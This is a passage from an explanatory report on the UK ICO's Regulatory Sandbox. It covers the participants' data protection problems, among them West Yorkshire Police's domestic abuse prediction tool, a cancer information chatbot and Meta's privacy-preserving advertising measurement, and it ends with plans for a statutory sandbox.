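Zamna needs its own lawful basis for processing the signals and is mainly responsible for keeping its cloud secure. The airlines can answer passengers' requests about their data, since Zamna cannot tell whose signals it holds. The ICO called the design a good example of building in data protection, but it did not audit the system. Zamna reported, based on penetration tests the ICO had not seen, that breaking the encryption would take between one and ten million years.

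Smart Data Foundry, a University of Edinburgh subsidiary that gives researchers access to financial data from companies such as Equifax, also needed to know when data was anonymous. Removing names would not be enough, because an unusually rich or indebted person might still be identifiable. The ICO advised that Smart Data Foundry could keep personal data indefinitely for research if it had suitable safeguards and reviewed what it still needed. The exit report is dated September 2023, which fits its position between July and October 2023 on the ICO's news page, although the page lists it under September 2022.

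### Banks, police and colleges

The Home Office and the trade body UK Finance facilitated a pilot in which banks planned to share a database of customers who might pose a risk of financial crime. After discussions with the ICO, the banks chose the smaller of two proposed sets of data, which left out the nature of the risk. They also agreed not to act against a customer solely because of an entry in the database. The Sandbox work ended in May 2023 without the planned 12-week trial, but eight banks later ran a pilot, and UK Finance (2024) published the findings.

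Thames Valley Police wanted to combine data from police, councils, health bodies and others to find the causes of serious violence. The ICO helped the force reduce the personal data it would use and warned the partners to keep law enforcement separate from their other work, because different rules on joint controllers apply. It also recommended telling the public about the project through meetings and at the services people use, as well as in a privacy notice.

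The Department for Education joined the Sandbox in November 2023, too late for the 2024 review. It was developing a digital "Education Credential" to let students over 16 manage their records and share them when they apply to and enrol in further education. The ICO says the department left in May 2025 and that the credential was meant to replace paper forms, repeated typing and photocopying.

The remaining participants were the Global Cyber Alliance, which was developing a platform to combat cybercrime, and CDD Services, which was designing a digital identity service to help veterans find housing, work and training.

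### What participants told the ICO

In its 2024 Insights Report, the ICO called the feedback from the 14 participants "overwhelmingly positive". Their scores for the Sandbox team averaged 9.1 out of 10 for the application stage, and scores from 13 of them averaged 9.7 for the planning stage. Participants rated things such as how quickly staff answered questions and how clear their advice was. They gave these scores before most of the work had begun, and the scores exclude organisations that the ICO had turned away.

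All eight participants who completed a survey after their projects agreed or strongly agreed that they better understood what the law required and felt more confident about developing products that protect privacy. Nearly all reported significant savings, for example on lawyers and consultants. Of the four who estimated their savings, two chose a range of £100,000 to £499,999 and two chose £20,000 to £49,999, for a combined total of between £240,000 and about £1.1 million.

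These answers are good evidence that participants found the staff helpful and the advice worthwhile, but poor evidence of legal compliance, since organisations can feel confident and still be wrong. Any estimate of savings also depends on a guess about what a participant would otherwise have spent. The ICO collected the answers itself from organisations it continued to regulate, which may have made the answers more favourable. Six of the 14 did not complete the closing survey, but the ICO had only recently introduced it, so they were not necessarily unhappy. The report does not cite any independent assessment of the Sandbox's effects.

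The changes to guidance are easier for outsiders to check. The ICO revised its text on biometric data after Yoti's project, and it says that the Zamna and Smart Data Foundry projects informed its draft guidance on anonymisation and PETs. It used problems common to the Zamna, Our Future Health and bank projects in an internal review of its policy on joint controllers. During the Thames Valley project, it worked with the Home Office to update the data protection passages in the national guidance on serious violence. That guidance applies to public bodies across England and Wales, so the work could affect many organisations that never entered the Sandbox.

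The ICO's *Creating up to £233 million of economic value for businesses* (2026) gives a much larger figure, valuing the regulator's support at up to about £233 million over five years, or an average of £47 million a year. This covers all of the ICO's services for businesses, including its helpline, online tools, cybersecurity advice and certification schemes, and there is no separate figure for the Sandbox. The ICO's innovation services as a whole directly supported 31 organisations in 2024/25, up from 28 the year before.

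## The 2024 intake: AI, advertising and policing

Seven projects joined the Sandbox in 2024, after the ICO shifted its themes towards emerging technologies. Three relied on AI: a police tool that predicts domestic abuse, a service that answers questions about cancer, and a system to prevent falls in care. Meta brought a new way to measure advertising. The other three involved drones, smartglasses and genetic genealogy.

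### Predicting domestic abuse in West Yorkshire

West Yorkshire Police, which serves about 2.2 million people, entered the Sandbox as an exceptional innovation and worked with the ICO from March 2024 to July 2025. Its Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool predicts whether domestic abuse will recur in the 12 months after an incident, and how seriously. The ICO's October 2025 exit report lists three possible predictions: no further domestic abuse, a "less serious" occurrence such as criminal damage under £5,000, or a "more serious" one such as sexual assault, kidnapping or arson endangering life. The force's own policies determine which offences count as more serious.

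Officers currently use a checklist called DASH to ask victims about abuse, stalking and so-called honour-based violence. Enough "yes" answers produce a high-risk grade and a referral to a conference where police and other agencies discuss the case. Researchers from the universities of Manchester and Seville studied 350,000 incidents at one large force and found that 96.3% of high-risk cases had wrongly received a standard or medium grade, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). The head of SafeLives, the charity that helped develop DASH, told Reuters that the problem was officers' values and behaviour, not the form.

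The questionnaire and the officers who use it may both be at fault. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, call the questionnaire flawed and find that officers' predictions are sometimes worse than chance. More skilled officers improved their predictions by using information from outside the questionnaire. Less skilled officers also used such information, but did worse.

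West Yorkshire's tool learns from past cases instead. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence Based Policing trained it on about 250,000 domestic abuse occurrences, with more than 140 predictor variables, and tested it on another 250,000. The force supplied records of 786,632 occurrences from 2010 to 2022, along with other crimes and incidents linked to the suspects and victims. When staff enter a new case, the software takes data about the suspect and victim from the force's crime records and makes a prediction. Officers are meant to consider the prediction alongside DASH and their own experience.

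The Centre later cut the number of variables after working out which ones contributed most to accuracy. The force wants the tool because it expects better predictions than DASH gives, but outsiders cannot yet check this because the exit report gives no accuracy figure for either the original or the revised model.

### When the tool and the officer disagree

Under the force's early plan, a supervisor would carry out an extra review if the tool predicted a more serious offence than the officer's DASH grade suggested, for example when the officer had graded the victim as medium risk. The force asked the ICO whether this might break section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which bars the police from taking a "significant decision" solely by automated means unless the law requires or authorises it.

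A human supervisor would still decide the final grade, but the software might determine which cases get a second look. The ICO told the force to ask whether a person played a meaningful part in that selection, and whether the review could lead to an outcome the case could not otherwise have reached. If officers and supervisors already examined every case in much the same way, the review would have no significant effect and section 49 would not apply.

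The force said that people scrutinised each case at several points. The ICO accepted that the effect might therefore be insignificant, but it left the assessment to the force and suggested drawing a decision tree to find any point where the tool changed the process.

This reasoning is awkward for a tool meant to catch cases that DASH misses, because the more often the extra review turns a medium grade into a high one, the more it helps victims and the harder it is to call insignificant under section 49. The force could avoid the problem by having a person decide whether to review each mismatch. The ICO also considered only the law in force before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions, so other forces cannot simply copy its answer.

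The ICO advised that the tool should produce a score only after the responding officer has made an assessment. This makes it harder for the officer to defer to the software from the start. The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommends the opposite order, with machine learning first screening people's criminal histories and a more sensitive assessment then separating the real high-risk cases from the false alarms. That would make more use of the predictions, but officers would see them before making their own assessment.

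The National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* reports that the College of Policing does not think existing models can replace the first interview or professional judgement. West Yorkshire Police does not propose to replace either. The ICO wanted the force to record when officers disagreed with the tool, but warned that an officer might overrule a correct prediction.

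### Bias, and a risk assessment that overlooked people

The force did not give the Cambridge Centre information about protected characteristics such as race. It also removed postcodes, which can act as proxies for ethnicity. The ICO advised the force to look for other proxies by measuring how strongly each variable correlated with a protected characteristic, and gave 70% to 100% as an example of a high correlation. It said the force should then check whether the variable explained differences in outcomes between groups, and how much removing it would reduce accuracy.

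Testing for bias still requires some of the data that the force kept out of training. The Centre was to compare the tool's error rates with those of DASH across groups by race, gender, disability and other characteristics. The force planned to give most weight to false negatives, where the tool misses a dangerous case, and false positives, where it predicts harm that does not occur. The ICO agreed, but objected to treating false positives as merely "wasteful", because needless police intervention can restrict someone's freedom.

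The force had incomplete data on some characteristics and few cases from some groups. More data might improve the predictions for those groups, but the ICO thought collecting it was "highly unlikely to be appropriate", because the police would then be collecting more data on minorities. It recommended relying on human intervention, governance and openness instead. These may limit the damage from a biased prediction, but they cannot show how biased the tool is.

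A more basic fault was that the force's draft DPIA scored the severity of risks on a scale that dealt mainly with budgets, performance and reputation, and hardly mentioned the people whose data the tool would use. The draft also had no scale for likelihood. The ICO told the force to put physical, emotional and material harm to individuals first. The force then wrote a new severity scale, which the ICO did not review, and added one for likelihood.

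The ICO also warned that a score could turn into a general flag against someone's name and influence police work unrelated to domestic abuse. The force planned to share scores with councils and other public bodies, and prosecutors and judges might also see them. The ICO advised the force to share only what each recipient needed, under an agreement that limited how the recipient could use it.

### From shadow pilot to live trial

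The force originally planned a "shadow pilot", in which it would run the tool on live cases alongside the existing process while the ICO received regular updates. It later chose a trial deployment in Leeds, and the ICO advised on the preparations instead. The Sandbox project therefore ended without live results.

The change may also make accuracy harder to measure. If the tool predicts a serious assault and officers prevent it, the prediction will look like a mistake. Grogger and colleagues had to adjust for the same effect when they assessed officers' own predictions.

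The Leeds trial was due to begin in 2025 and last six months, with accuracy measured after 12 months. The force also planned monthly comparisons with DASH to detect any bias sooner. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026, though a late start could explain that. The ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026), a notice dated 11 June, records a data protection audit that the force agreed to, but does not mention the tool.

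### A cancer information service that never launched

The Cancer Awareness Trust, a charity that joined the sandbox in April 2024, wanted to build a free website where anyone could type a question about cancer and get a reliable answer. It planned to use retrieval-augmented generation. The system would search a library of research, clinical guidance and patients' stories from trusted organisations, then pass the relevant documents to a commercial generative AI model, which would write an answer from them. Cancer specialists would check the library. Using checked sources reduces the risk of invented answers, but the model can still misrepresent a good source, and the ICO considered inaccuracy a particularly serious risk in a health service.

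The charity planned a basic service without accounts and, later, a personalised one that would remember users' details. Consent looked impractical for the basic service, partly because people might ask on behalf of a child or a sick relative. The ICO thought legitimate interests could be a better lawful basis if the charity limited its use of data and considered the effects on people who were seriously ill. Consent might work for the personalised service if the charity asked for it when someone opened an account and did not make it a condition of getting help.

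The charity also needed an Article 9 condition to process health data. Explicit consent was the ICO's provisional answer for Good With's chatbot, but it raised the same difficulties here, so the ICO pointed to the substantial public interest conditions, including one for supporting people with a particular medical condition. The charity would have had to show why it could not reasonably obtain explicit consent. If it also wanted to tailor support to people's faith, for example, a condition that covered health data would probably not cover data about religion.

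The charity hoped to share anonymous insights about users' needs with other organisations. But an IP address, a location or a detailed question about a rare cancer might identify someone even without a name or account. The ICO suggested filtering personal details out of questions, answers and system logs, and testing whether a determined outsider could still identify people. It concluded that full anonymity was hard to guarantee and that the charity might have to treat some of the data as pseudonymised.

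The charity's second DPIA was clearer than its first, but it still had work to do on data sharing, anonymisation and how it would keep the library up to date. The charity went into liquidation before the ICO published the exit report in March 2026, so the ICO concentrated on lessons for other organisations.

### Measuring adverts without following individuals

Advertisers usually want to know whether people who saw an advert went on to buy something. Many companies find out with third-party cookies, which can track a person from one website to another. The ICO described how Meta's alternative, Privacy Preserving Attribution, is meant to count these purchases without showing anyone an individual's browsing history.

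Suppose someone sees an advert for shoes on a news site and buys a pair the next day. The news site stores a record of the advert on her device, and the shop's website later sends details of the purchase to the device. If the two match, the device produces an encrypted contribution to the shop's statistics. The shop receives the contribution but cannot read it, and sends it in a batch with other people's to two independent "helper" organisations.

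The helpers use secure multiparty computation. Each contribution is split into two "secret shares", which look like random numbers, and each helper can decrypt only one of them. In a simple version, a £40 purchase might become 913 and minus 873. Each helper adds up its own shares from all the shoppers, and the sum of the two totals is the value of all the sales. Neither helper learns what any one person spent. The system then adds random noise to the result, so that it reveals little about any individual, and sends the shop a statistical report.

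The ICO expected every stage before this final report to involve personal data. The system has to tell one person's activity from another's to match adverts with purchases, and a shop may hold customer records that could help to identify people. The ICO regarded each secret share as pseudonymised data, like Zamna's encrypted passport records, and the other share as the additional information.

The final report could be anonymous if groups were large enough, the noise was strong enough, and advertisers could not combine reports over time to single people out. The ICO declined to set numerical limits because the right ones depend on the data and on what else an organisation knows. It advised starting with very private settings, testing them, and publishing the values chosen. It also pointed out some gaps. For example, someone who uses two browsers might have a separate privacy allowance in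 each, and websites with the same owner might pool their information.

The ICO's conclusion on consent was less favourable to Meta. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations require consent to store or read information on someone's device, with few exceptions. Meta's system does both, and the rule applies however briefly the information stays on the device. The ICO found that the exception for "strictly necessary" storage did not apply, because users do not need a website to measure its adverts.

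So Meta's design would need consent, like the cookies it might replace, although the ICO accepted that it could reduce the risks to people if implemented well. The rule depends on whether a company uses the device's storage, not on how well the system protects privacy, so companies have less reason to pay for the more private option. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Meta questions UK ICO's stance after cookie alternative analysis* that Meta complained that the ICO encouraged privacy-enhancing technologies but did not support them in its conclusions. Meta also said that a sandbox should promote innovation as well as give compliance advice. Meta is continuing to develop the system with other technology companies.

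The Data (Use and Access) Act has since created exceptions for some analytics cookies but not for advertising cookies, according to Rijo's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026). When the Meta report came out in September 2025, the ICO was also reviewing how it enforces the consent rule for online advertising.

### The other entrants

Kestrix, which joined in April 2024, analyses thermal images of buildings to find where they lose heat and to plan insulation work. It wanted help with data protection and with public concern about drones. It left in May 2025, according to the ICO, which has published an exit report.

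Eclipse Digital Solutions and Geutebruck (UK) joined the sandbox in May 2024 with a product called Visual Intelligence, which uses AI and sensors in bedrooms and common areas to predict and prevent falls. A related product, Vytal Intel, connects to more than 200 kinds of device and can detect changes in heart rate or breathing. The companies left in November 2025, but the ICO's page of completed projects has no link to an exit report for them.

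The Metropolitan Police joined in July 2024 to study investigative genetic genealogy, which searches genetic databases for relatives of an unknown person and could, for example, help identify human remains. The force and its partners were still assessing whether the method was feasible and proportionate, according to the ICO's *Current projects*. A person's DNA reveals information about relatives who never agreed to a test, and the ICO's *Privacy must still come first* (2024) lists such third-party data among its concerns about genomics.

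Animorph, a co-operative, joined in September 2024 with CrossSense, an app for smartglasses that reminds people with dementia about tasks and objects at home. The app processes data locally because the glasses can record everything around the wearer. Updates and any future move to the cloud could weaken that protection. The ICO's published lists show no exit for Animorph or the Metropolitan Police, but its list of current projects still includes some that have finished.

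None of the seven seems to have entered under the biometrics theme, even though it was open throughout the year. The ICO has not published the theme for every project, but it does not describe any of them as biometric. The Metropolitan Police project uses genetic data, which the UK GDPR treats as a separate category from biometric data.

### A sandbox that could suspend the rules

Participants may test their products on real people's data, as the ICO's *Processing data in the Sandbox* confirms, but only within the law. The ICO has acknowledged that this restriction prevents some useful experiments. According to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox*, the ICO said that existing sandboxes cannot readily support live tests that push the boundaries of data protection principles, and that they struggle with problems that several regulators must consider together.

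The ICO used money from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office to commission research on economic impact and demand, and a citizens' jury to gather the public's views, according to WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*. The ICO published its findings on 30 July 2026. It concluded that a statutory sandbox was feasible but would need primary legislation and safeguards for individual rights and the regulator's independence, according to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026).

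The ICO expected the scheme to bring significant benefits but have few users. It estimated that about 36 organisations could use it through 2040, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*. That is fewer than three a year, compared with the seven projects that joined the existing Sandbox in 2024. The case for new legislation therefore depends on a few experiments being very valuable and on enough protection remaining for the people whose data they use.

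Some campaigners already doubt that the ICO protects people well enough under the ordinary rules. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* argues that the regulator relies on weak reprimands, and says it took "regulatory action" on one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. The campaign is about enforcement in general, not the proposed sandbox, but the same regulator would have to supervise companies allowed to depart from the law.

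The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* proposes an economy-wide sandbox for AI products that current regulation holds back. A planned Regulating for Growth Bill would include "sandboxing powers", according to MLex's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*. An advisory version of the Lab is starting with legal services and conveyancing, and the ICO (2026) said in June that it would work on this with three legal regulators. Their cooperation may help with problems that fall under more than one regulator, but it does not exempt anyone from data protection law.

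No legislation for a statutory data protection sandbox appears to have passed by early December 2026. The decision is up to the government. For now, the existing Sandbox continues as an advisory service. In July the ICO promised to make it faster and to give participants clearer conclusions.
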